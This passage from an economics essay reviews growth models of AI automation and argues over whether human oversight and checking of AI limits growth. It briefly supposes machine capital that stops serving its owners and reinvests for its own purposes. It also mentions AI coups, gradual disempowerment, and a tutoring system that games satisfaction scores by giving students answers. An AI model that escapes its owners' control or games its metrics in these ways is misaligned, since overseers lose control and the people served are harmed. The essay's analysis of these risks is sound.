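| 2030 | – | – | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | – | – | 7.4 | 23.5 |
| 2060 | 1.13 | 1.15 | – | – |
| 2080 | 1.35 | 1.38 | – | – |

In the slow version, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. For the first 75 years, Jones and Tonetti can't distinguish the path with permanent human tasks from the other two. So anyone who accepts the slow version can make a forecast to the end of the century without settling whether machines will ever do all the oversight. The three paths eventually diverge. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that under full automation income becomes infinite in about two centuries.

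In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks.

We can use the income figures to estimate roughly when it starts to matter whether people keep the last 3 per cent of tasks permanently. Labour's share of income is nearly constant in the baseline case, so income rises mainly because people concentrate on fewer tasks. This implies that in the fast version people do about 20 per cent of tasks in 2020, 8 per cent in 2040 and 3 per cent in 2050. In the slow version they still do about 7 per cent in 2080. The last 3 per cent should start to make a visible difference when people do about 5 per cent of tasks, which happens in the mid-2040s in the fast version and in the 2090s in the slow one. A forecaster using the fast version therefore has about 20 years,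 rather than 75, before the assumption about permanent human tasks starts to determine the result.

### Is oversight one of the lasting tasks?

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work they expect people to keep doing for decades: sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a sensitive business deal and playing professional sport. None of these is overseeing AI. The business deal comes closest because it involves direction, since the negotiator has to know what the company would and wouldn't give up.

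In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones does mention directing the work, saying that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test" as well as choose the matrix. The slides for an earlier talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), cover checking, listing quality control among the tasks that can ruin a product if they go wrong. But people won't necessarily keep doing a task because it is essential now, since robots already do essential tasks such as spray-painting cars.

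For the historical data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for tasks that already existed in 1950 and named management as an important category. Their estimates of automation therefore include some directing and checking, alongside tasks such as engine assembly and tyre fitting. Checking a language model's work didn't exist in 1950, so it counts only if it falls under an older task such as management or inspection. Jones and Tonetti report only the average across tasks, so someone would have to separate out management to see whether machines took it over more slowly than other work.

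### Who chooses the research

The model grew out of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones set the pace of automation in advance and assume that machines don't get better at the tasks they already do. They warn that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but find that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Research requires choosing which hypothesis to test, so the explosive case assumes that AI directs the research as well as carrying it out.

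In Jones and Tonetti's model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all the tasks they can do. Nobody in the model decides whether to study batteries or vaccines, so choosing what to research, the job Jones gives to people in his essay, has no separate place in the equations.

Other economists have modelled automated research more directly. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) ask whether automating AI research alone would be enough for a growth explosion. Epoch AI, a research group, built *GATE* (2025), a simulator in which progress in compute, algorithms and automation drives output. Users can vary its parameters and policies. Jones and Tonetti cite both among the works that find explosive growth possible. Growth models of this kind measure research by quantity and don't usually make the choice of topic a separate input, so when AI supplies all the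 research in them, it implicitly chooses the topics too.

Leaving the choice of research topics to people can make a large difference to growth. Suppose that choosing topics is 5 per cent of the cost of research, that people do a fixed amount of it, and that AI does everything else without limit. With σ at 0.3, effective research rises to at most 3.6 times its initial level. Because ideas get harder to find in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, this eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 53 per cent, before counting any feedback from higher output. Machines still become nearly six times as productive, which is a large gain but not explosive growth.

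### The dispute over σ

Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in their January slides and 0.3 in their March draft. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, reports a value of 0.2 from the paper. Jones and Tonetti have good reason to go below the usual estimates, which are only an upper bound, but how far below is a judgement. That choice matters a great deal in the simple calculations, where unlimited cognitive work adds 50 per cent to GDP at 0.5 and 11 per cent at 0.2.

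σ affects the simulations less than one would expect from these numbers. With σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti found in January that income would be 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. The March figures, with σ at 0.3, are 3 and 13 per cent. The change is small because both sets of simulations must reproduce the same past growth. With the higher σ, the historical data imply that machines have improved at least 6.2 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The gap between the slow and fast versions shows that the assumed speed of machine improvement matters far more than σ over the next few decades. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ.

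In the very long run, a small change in σ can completely change the outcome. In the baseline case, the outcome depends on Φ, which measures how strongly extra output leads, through ideas and automation, to still more output. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Φ was 1.40 in January. In the slow version of the March draft it is 0.95, and growth very slowly approaches 19 per cent a year.

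That 0.95 looks doubtful, because it is based on capital's share of income settling at 36 per cent. The draft's own formula gives a share of 41 per cent when σ is 0.3, and Φ is then about 1.1, so growth would explode. The formula gives 36 per cent when σ is 0.2. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary, and the slip hardly affects the forecasts for this century. But the very long-run result of the slow version is too sensitive to support much confidence about whether growth eventually explodes.

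Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is right about the end state. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, output under full automation depends on capital alone, whatever the value of σ. But the argument doesn't establish how long the last human tasks hold growth back before that point.

### New ways of working

The model's fixed list of tasks may be too rigid for AI, because a firm can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing how it works. For example, a firm that has someone read every automated reply before it goes out could instead hold each reply for an hour and let the customer cancel it.

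Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as "new procedures" for old tasks, as when a GPS-guided tractor becomes a new way to till the soil. They also point out that when tasks are complements, adding a task can reduce output, because it adds another weak link. Treating new methods this way is reasonable for farming, where somebody or something still has to till. It works less well for oversight, because some new methods remove the need for checking instead of making it faster. In the model, that would mean deleting a task, which isn't possible because the list of tasks is fixed. Even so, removing some of the checks would raise the limit on growth but not remove it. Removing half of the oversight has the same effect as automating half of it, and at σ = 0.3 it raises the ceiling from 3.6 times to 4.9.

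In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. If they worked together, better machines would also make people faster at the bottlenecks. For example, an AI system could summarise a week of the correspondence agent's log so that the head of the research group finds the wrongly declined invitation in a minute instead of an hour. If such help raised people's productivity at oversight by 2 per cent a year, long-run growth would be 2 per cent instead of 0.5.

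One answer is to divide the task, as Jones and Tonetti did when they had ChatGPT break partly automated tasks into subtasks. Here, the machine reads and summarizes the log, leaving only the group head's decision about whether declining the invitation was a mistake. The summary doesn't make her decide any faster. This answer is convincing if her decision can't be improved, but a good summary might help her decide better, and then the two subtasks aren't separate in the way the model requires.

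Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, alongside capital and labour, so that the stock of AI workers can grow through its own investment. But if AI workers can't do the last 3 per cent of tasks, the long-run limit stays the same. Coey's point about the direction of research is more damaging to the model. Ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. We should therefore expect more research on automating oversight as it becomes scarce and expensive. Jones and Tonetti could still reply that an incentive doesn't make a task possible, and that no amount of research helps if 3 per cent of tasks are permanently human. That reply is much weaker in the other two cases, where the only question is how long automation takes.

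### How fast

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fast version of Jones's May slides. Most of the difference comes from robots. Bayesian Investor expects them to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person around the end of the 2020s, and to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's five examples are needed for growth. The argument is based partly on how rapidly the length of tasks AI can complete has increased, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and partly on the age of Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

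Jones replies that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. These examples are good reasons to expect slow change in physical work and in organisations. They are weaker evidence about tasks like checking a contract, for which an AI system needs no robot or new infrastructure. If oversight turns out to be mostly desk work, machines could take it over well before they can rewire a house, and physical tasks like rewiring, rather than oversight, would then limit growth.

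Forecasters tend to expect gradual rather than explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In each group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5 per cent. Government and private forecasts for the medium run typically assume 2.0 per cent. The modest figure from AI companies' own employees is striking, though the median does not reflect those who expect explosive growth.

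Coey doubts that past data can settle the matter, because AI may change the parameters. For example, Jones and Tonetti draw on earlier research to set the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find at −2. If AI helped scientists find and combine existing work, and the parameter rose to −1, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then explode even if σ and the share of tasks that people keep stayed the same. Coey calls the evidence for such a shift anecdotal so far and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

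## Restrepo, Korinek and Suh: economies where AI can do all the work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the outcome in the very long run depends on whether people always keep a few tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes they don't have to. His chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute. AGI systems need no human "input, guidance, or effort", so machines can direct and check work as well as carry it out.

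### Work by people or by compute

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes the amount done as

X = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, though it may be very large. A human therapist may have a touch that software lacks, but he argues that an AI therapist with enough compute could compensate by never tiring and always being available. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

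He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can't grow forever unless the economy does ever more of that work or its value rises without limit. It is *supplementary* if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays limited. Oversight could be either, since his examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics and decision making, and those of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and judicial work.

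Restrepo derives five main results:

1. Compute eventually does at least some of all bottleneck work. If people alone did one bottleneck, growing compute would produce more and more of everything else, and it would pay to move some of it across.
2. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
3. Output becomes a sum of what compute contributes and what people contribute, and it grows as fast as compute.
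4. Wages settle at or below the value of the compute that would replace the worker.
5. Labour's share of income falls to zero.

An example economy with one worker and two tasks, execution and oversight, shows where the wage comes from. The tasks have equal weights, and σ is 0.5. AI needs one unit of compute to match an hour of execution and four to match an hour of oversight. Without compute, the worker does both tasks and earns £40 an hour.

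With two units of compute, machines do the execution, and the worker does all the oversight and earns £71 an hour. A unit of compute is then worth £17.78 an hour, so the four units that could replace the worker also cost £71 an hour. If compute grows further, firms use some of it for oversight, and the wage stops rising.

| Units of compute | Output per hour, AI can oversee | Wage, AI can oversee | Output per hour, only people may oversee | Wage, only people may oversee |
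|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| 2 | £107 | £71 | £107 | £71 |
| 10 | £249 | £71 | £145 | £132 |
| 100 | £1,849 | £71 | £158 | £157 |
| 1,000 | £17,849 | £71 | £160 | £160 |

If AI can oversee, labour's share of income falls from 67 per cent to 0.4 per cent as compute grows from two units to a thousand. How soon that might happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. The blog post *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) assumes 100 million human-equivalent AIs in 2030, doubling every year. At that pace they would outnumber eight billion people in about 2036, and labour's share would then be at most half. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of a thousand, and a difference that large would shift the date by ten years.

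If AI can already oversee and firms only lack compute, the wage climbs smoothly to £71 and stays there. If compute is plentiful but nobody has yet worked out how to automate oversight, the wage climbs towards £160, then drops abruptly to £71 when somebody does. High pay therefore doesn't mean the job is safe, which is also true for Ide and Talamàs's top supervisors.

When Restrepo also lets AI do science, the economy grows faster than compute, but growth doesn't explode, because he sets the path of compute in advance instead of letting higher output pay for more of it. In *Discussion*, their published comments, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) ask for models that explain where the compute comes from. They doubt that it will keep growing so fast, since chips now improve more slowly. Their example of a task that might need enormous amounts of compute is the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on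 which the best AI had scored 16 per cent. This example is out of date, since newer models have scored far higher, but the commenters are still right that a task AI can do may be cheaper to give to a person.

### When only people may approve

Suppose only people can do the oversight, because the law requires it or because customers distrust machines. In Restrepo's terms, α for oversight is then infinite, which violates his first premise. As the last two columns of the table show, output never exceeds £160 however much compute the economy has, and labour receives almost all of the income instead of almost none. Oversight here is a weak link that is never automated, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

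How badly the growth result fails depends on σ. At σ = 1, output would keep growing, but only half as fast as compute. At σ = 2, output would eventually grow as fast as compute. The overseer's pay would also rise without limit, so oversight would still be a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition. In a podcast episode with Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell says bottlenecks occur when σ is 1 or below. His definition is narrower than Restrepo's but a better guide to whether growth slows.

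Benzell's example of work that only people may do is a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Andrey Fradkin, his co-host, thinks a virtual priest could collect the money. Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. The ceremony is supplementary, because the rest of the economy can grow without more of it, so it can stay reserved for people by custom without slowing growth. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about sport, where people pay to watch human effort. They suggest a looser definition of AGI, under which AI only has to do enough kinds of work for output to grow forever.

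Whether approval is a bottleneck depends on how often production has to wait for it. The number of divorce hearings grows with the number of couples, so a rule that only human judges may hold them wouldn't slow the economy much. But if a person has to approve every loan, drug and power station, the number of approvals grows with output. Commercial lawsuits probably grow with trade as well, so judicial work is probably not all supplementary.

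Such a law also limits growth only if each approval takes a certain amount of human attention. If an official can approve ten thousand decisions with one signature, the law doesn't hold up production.

In the example with 100 units of compute, the law raises the worker's pay from £71 to £157 but reduces output by about £1,690 an hour. Without the law, a 5 per cent tax on income from compute would give the worker the same rise. Reserving a bottleneck for people is therefore a very wasteful way to support incomes, provided somebody levies the tax.

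### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. In the model, the complexity of the hardest task machines can do rises steadily over time, roughly as computing power does. Once machines can do a task, a unit of capital does as much of it as a unit of labour.

People will always have some work that machines can't do if there is no limit to how complex human tasks get, but if the human brain's finite computing power sets a limit, machines will be able to do every task from a definite date.

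Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation eventually lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by giving workers more machines to work with. Labour stays scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's illustration with σ at 0.2, wages peak when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and have fallen about 85 per cent from that peak by the time machines can do 91 per cent. From then on, a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital, even though machines still can't do some tasks.

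If task complexity has no limit, what happens to wages depends on the speed of automation. With the parameters of Korinek and Suh's simulations, and σ at 0.5, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti put the American rate since 1950 at about 1.7 per cent, far below both thresholds.

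If the complexity of tasks has a limit, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, based on a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last task, and output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In the five-year version, wages collapse after about three years. Their starting values imply that wages end up about 64 per cent below their initial level.

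### Better off than when?

Restrepo finds that AGI can't push total wages below their pre-AGI level. He argues that some workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as people did before. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximise output, so moving workers into the zone can't raise it. They must therefore already contribute, and earn, at least as much as they would there.

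This result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's, though the two seem to conflict, because the papers compare AGI with different starting economies. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In the two-task example, the wage there is £40, so the £71 wage under AGI is a gain. But a worker who earned £157 because AI could do everything except oversee would lose more than half of it when AI learned to oversee. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines can already do 61 per cent of tasks. When wages collapse in their model, they fall to exactly what people would earn with no machines, so they never go below Restrepo's floor.

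Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to today's workers. Thompson and colleagues likewise object that Restrepo's result doesn't settle whether workers gain when an economy moves from partial to full automation.

The floor also requires that people in the no-AGI zone can get land, energy and materials. Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the wood before anyone could make a knife from it. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if other resources are scarce, but replies that the total income from wages and those resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land could still be worse off. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation and an endless supply of human tasks.

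### Judges, priests and lawmakers

Society may reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges, priests and lawmakers as examples. Reserving judges' work for people limits output in their model, where all tasks are complements, but not in Restrepo's classification.

Suppose society permanently reserves a fixed share of tasks for people, while machines can do everything else and investment continues until it no longer pays. Korinek and Suh's parameters then give these long-run results:

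| Share of tasks reserved for people | Output, as a multiple of its starting level | Pay, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| None | no ceiling | 0.36 |
| 1% | about 1,100 | about 810 |
| 5% | 47 | 35 |
| 10% | 12 | 10 |

Reserving even a little work for people turns a collapse in pay into a huge rise. It also eventually stops growth, but not soon. At 18 per cent a year, output would take about 40 years to rise 1,100-fold. Korinek and Suh find the same delay when they simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

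The pay figures assume that all workers move into the reserved jobs and do them equally well. If only trained lawyers can be judges, the gains go to lawyers. In Korinek and Suh's version where workers differ in skill, everyone whose skills a machine can match earns only what it costs to rent the machine.

Reserving this work for humans may not last either. Korinek and Suh expect that if AI judges become demonstrably fairer, it will be hard to justify leaving cases to people who make more mistakes. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) adds that human services take up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. For example, a litigant who could get a good machine ruling today might not wait a year for a human one.

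The essay also points out that machines may be able to build more machines without human labour, even if consumers still want some human services. In that case, a preference for human judges wouldn't slow investment, but a law requiring a person to approve each new data centre would.

### Machines that do what their owners want

Neither paper's model requires people to direct or check the work, but both assume that people own the machines and that the machines serve people. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household decides how much to save and owns all the capital, so a collapse in wages doesn't make it poor. Restrepo discusses what happens if ownership is unequal, and suggests providing a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

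The assumption that machines serve people is harder to see. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's production function combines technology with consumers' preferences, so "output" already means something people value. The equations do not represent a machine that works efficiently towards a goal nobody wants. In this sense people still direct the economy, although doing so takes them no working time.

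Korinek and Suh's parameters can be used to calculate what would happen if some machines stopped serving the household. In the long run, the household consumes 44 per cent of output and capital grows by 18 per cent a year. A stock of machines that reinvested all its output would grow by 40 per cent a year. If 1 per cent of the capital began doing this for its own purposes, it would be as large as the rest after about 21 years. Total output would grow faster than before, so the usual statistics would look good. A rich person who saved everything would accumulate capital in the same way, but would at least be subject to tax and inheritance laws.

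### Is AI equipment or an agent?

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that the words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists because they separate humans from everything else, and economists attach assumptions to each word. Economists are used to capital that people own and operate, such as a lathe. AGI as Byrnes defines it could found companies, do research and learn new skills without anyone operating it. Growiec, an economics professor who agrees, writes that colleagues tend to assume AI will always be "a tool in people's hands". He proposes dividing inputs into physical work and information processing instead.

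This objection only partly applies to Restrepo and to Korinek and Suh. In their models, machines can do anything a worker can, without an operator. But the machines don't own anything or decide how to use the income they generate.

Treating AI as labour doesn't fix this. *Taking AGI literally bananas* puts AI into a standard growth model as labour, with a labour share of two-thirds, and calculates that GDP rises by a third each year if the effective workforce doubles. (The formula actually gives 59 per cent.) The calculation helps show how fast output could grow, but it doesn't determine who receives the AI workers' wages or how those wages are spent.

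A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* replies to Byrnes that economists leave out AI entrepreneurs and AI coups because they don't expect AI to have the necessary abilities or inclinations, not because they confuse AI with equipment. Byrnes answers that he doesn't mind economists who say this openly and objects only to those who have never considered that AI might have them. Some economists clearly have considered it. RAND, for example, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI works autonomously and copies itself.

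Another commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* gives a better reply, arguing that as long as AI spends as its owners wish, its profits and losses are theirs and ordinary economics works. On this view, anyone who wants to model AI as a separate agent should first show that it would spend independently. Byrnes responds that under slavery, food for enslaved farm workers would presumably count as a business cost, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers were legally free but lived the same lives, GDP would rise on paper. He is right that accounting categories don't determine what the AI systems would actually be doing, but the commenter is right that the economic consequences depend on whether owners keep control, which is a question about AI systems rather than economics.

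### Institutions that need people

Most people could lose out even if owners keep control of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given it reason to educate people and grant them rights. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so.

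Restrepo ends his chapter by observing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". He treats this mainly as a question of meaning and purpose. For Kulveit and colleagues it is also a question of power, because people who would be missed can threaten to strike. (Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that people will still be missed, as checkers.)

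Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. This is close to Restrepo's result, in which wages are good but labour's share of income vanishes. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Restrepo's lower bound on wages doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't hold once such resources are scarce.

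They also doubt that human oversight would prevent either outcome. AI work may be too fast and complex to oversee closely, and firms that insist on strict oversight would lose business to firms that don't. The second claim assumes that oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and whether it does will vary by industry. A law requiring strict oversight from every competitor would also remove much of the pressure to relax it, at least within one country.

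The economists propose redistribution, which would be cheap. In the two-task example, a 5 per cent tax on the income from compute more than doubles the worker's income. The disagreement is over whether governments would keep collecting and sharing the money. Pensions are some evidence that they would, since most pensioners no longer work and governments still pay them. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect pensions of their own. Nobody has observed a state that needs no workers, so historical evidence can't settle the question.

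Thompson and colleagues share some of this worry, warning that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and that workers might then not receive the value of what they produce. If so, even the £71 isn't guaranteed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a weakness in the more extreme versions, because chip factories and power grids also depend on working institutions, and a severe decline might slow AI down.

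If Kulveit and colleagues are right, reserving work for people has a benefit that the wage calculations don't include, but only if the work is a bottleneck. Officials who must approve every power station can halt the economy by refusing to sign, whereas a strike by the priests in Benzell's ceremony would only upset some families. The jobs that reduce output most when reserved for people would therefore also give people the most power.

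## Catalini, Hui and Wu: human checking as the limit on growth

Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's both assume that people value whatever machines produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu object that cheap output may be worth little until someone checks its quality, and that most economic models omit this step. In their model, work by AI agents adds to output only if people can afford to check it, so human checking becomes the scarce input.

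### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

For each kind of task, the model compares two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ checker's experience

The cost of automating a task falls quickly because compute and knowledge both grow. The cost of checking the result falls only if checkers gain experience faster than their pay rises, or if outcomes become clear sooner.

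Suppose a checker with an experience level of 1 earns £40 an hour. If mistakes in a contract become apparent within half an hour, checking it costs £20, or £10 if the checker has twice the experience for the same pay. If a start-up investment takes ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, to succeed or fail, checking it costs £800,000.

Verifying a business plan can take ten years, most of it spent waiting for the outcome. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the wait as a cost because the checker stays responsible until the outcome is clear. Their cost to verify therefore includes both checking and accountability, and accountability needn't take up human time. They mention a voice agent that ElevenLabs launched with insurance in February 2026, after simulated attacks had allowed insurers to assess its risk. The insurers bear that risk with capital rather than labour.

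A firm gives a task to agents if automating it costs less than the wage, and has people check the work if that costs less than a set budget. Take 100 kinds of task. Suppose agents are cheaper for 60 of them, people can afford to check 50, and 35 meet both conditions. The model then has four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are cheaper | Safe industrial zone: 35 kinds, such as mathematical proofs | Runaway risk zone: 25 kinds, such as code with a deeply hidden flaw |
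| People are cheaper | Human artisan zone: 15 kinds, such as rewiring a house | Pure tacit zone: 25 kinds, such as choosing which start-up to fund |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can check, here 60 − 50, or 10 percentage points. It understates the danger, since agents do 25 kinds of task unchecked. The paper uses *verifiable share* in two senses, which here give 35 per cent of all tasks and 58 per cent of the tasks that agents do. If cheaper compute let agents do 90 kinds of task and people could check 45 of those, the verifiable share would rise to 45 per cent of all tasks but fall to 50 per cent of the tasks that agents do.

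Unchecked work can do harm:

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Alignment here means how far agents do what people intend. If people check 58 of 100 units of agent labour and alignment is 90 per cent, about 4 of the 42 unchecked units do harm. One of the paper's examples is teaching software that wins high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The harm uses up resources that could have gone into consumption or investment, though measured output may look healthy. Firms tolerate it because much of the harm falls on other people. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

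This equation assumes that checked work never does harm, so it treats checks as perfect, as Demirer and colleagues do. The model also gives unchecked work no value. In the example, 38 of the 42 unchecked units did what people wanted, but the model doesn't count them as output. An accurate translation is useful even if nobody checked it. If the model counted those 38 units, agents would contribute 96 units instead of 58, and checking would matter much less for growth.

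### Does checking cap growth?

The model combines human and agent work into what it calls effective labour. With the notation slightly simplified:

effective labour = N^(1−α) × M^α

N = experience × human time spent steering and checking

M = human time on measurable work + verifiable share × agent labour

M is the measurable part, work whose results a metric can capture. Agents can replace people completely in M. N is the non-measurable part, which covers direction as well as checking, and only people can supply it.

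If both exponents are a half and the human time in M is negligible, this is the earlier two-task example with σ = 1. A hundredfold rise in verified agent labour again raises the total tenfold if N stays fixed, and a hundredfold if agents supply both parts. A smaller exponent on the human part weakens the limit.

| Exponent on the human part | Verified agent labour × 100 | Verified agent labour × 10,000 |
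|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 0.1 | × 63 | × 3,981 |
| 0.01 | × 95 | × 9,120 |
| Agents supply both parts | × 100 | × 10,000 |

Fixed human checking slows the rise in effective labour but never stops it, because this formula sets σ at 1. Yet Catalini, Hui and Wu write that economic value "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for their co-author's business school, also reports that limited checking will "put a cap" on the benefits. There would be a cap if σ were below 1, but Catalini, Hui and Wu chose σ = 1 to keep the model simple. They also write that if AI does 99 per cent of execution, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight is enough to prevent runaway growth. If that 1 per cent is the exponent on the human part, fixed oversight barely slows the rise in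 effective labour in their formula.

Agents can even speed up growth in this model while people do all the checking. A fixed fraction of capital goes into compute, so agent labour grows along with capital. If the verifiable share, alignment and the human part all stay constant, then

long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ [(1 − φ)(1 − α)]

where φ is the exponent on capital. With φ at a third, α at a half and technology improving by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 3 per cent a year. Without agents it would grow by 1.5 per cent. The harm from unchecked work acts like extra wear on capital, which lowers output but not its long-run growth rate. If agents supplied both parts, growth would keep accelerating.

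Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that its economic theory was included more for show than to support them. The theory contradicts the paper's prose on whether human checking caps growth.

A cap is possible if the verifiable share falls. Suppose agent labour rises from 100 units to 1,000 while the verifiable share falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Verified labour stays at 50 units, so the extra agents only add harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the share to approach zero in the long run, because firms can add agents much faster than people can add hours of checking.

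This doesn't follow from their definition of the share, though it is plausible. The share depends on which kinds of task people can afford to check, not on how much work there is or how many hours people spend checking. If people can afford to check one contract, the model treats a billion contracts as equally verifiable. We could get a cap by adding a limit on volume. If an hour of checking covers at most 20 hours of agent work, and the economy starts with one hour of each, effective labour can rise to at most √20, or about 4.5, times its starting level. This limit is like the one on a manager's span in Farach's model, and somebody would have to measure it.

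### Losing the checkers

The verifiable share could also fall because there are fewer good checkers. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe two ways for automation to cause this. The first is the "missing junior loop". People become expert by doing routine work, so if agents take over that work, fewer people learn enough to check it. In the simplest version of the model, experience eventually settles at

experience = (time on measurable work + time on simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

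Suppose people spend half their time on measurable work and half on steering and checking, and experience fades by 5 per cent a year. Experience then settles at 10. If agents reduce measurable work to a tenth of people's time, experience eventually falls to 2 and the cost to verify rises fivefold. The first half of that fall takes about 14 years, so firms could profit from cutting junior jobs for a long time before they noticed a shortage of experts.

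The human part, N, depends on what people do with the time they save. If they spend all of it on checking, N falls from 10 × 0.5 = 5 to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, because the checkers know much less, which outweighs the extra hours of checking. If they spend it on simulated practice, N stays at 5. The paper therefore recommends "flight simulators for work". This calculation assumes that an hour in the simulator teaches as much as an hour on the job, but a fuller version of the model doesn't require that assumption.

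The model also assumes that people learn nothing from checking. That seems wrong, and the paper itself suggests training juniors through supervised checking. If an hour of checking built half as much experience as an hour of routine work, experience would fall from 15 to 11 in this example, but N would rise from 7.5 to 9.9. The shortage of checkers therefore depends heavily on how much people learn from checking.

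As evidence, Catalini, Hui and Wu cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces work rather than assisting with it. This fits the first half of the argument, that firms need fewer juniors. It will take years to find out whether the juniors who get jobs become worse checkers.

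The second mechanism is the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft or an engineer explains why a program isn't ready for release, their feedback becomes training data. The next system needs less correcting, so the expert's knowledge loses value. Experts might all be better off withholding what they know, but each gains by selling it before a competitor does.

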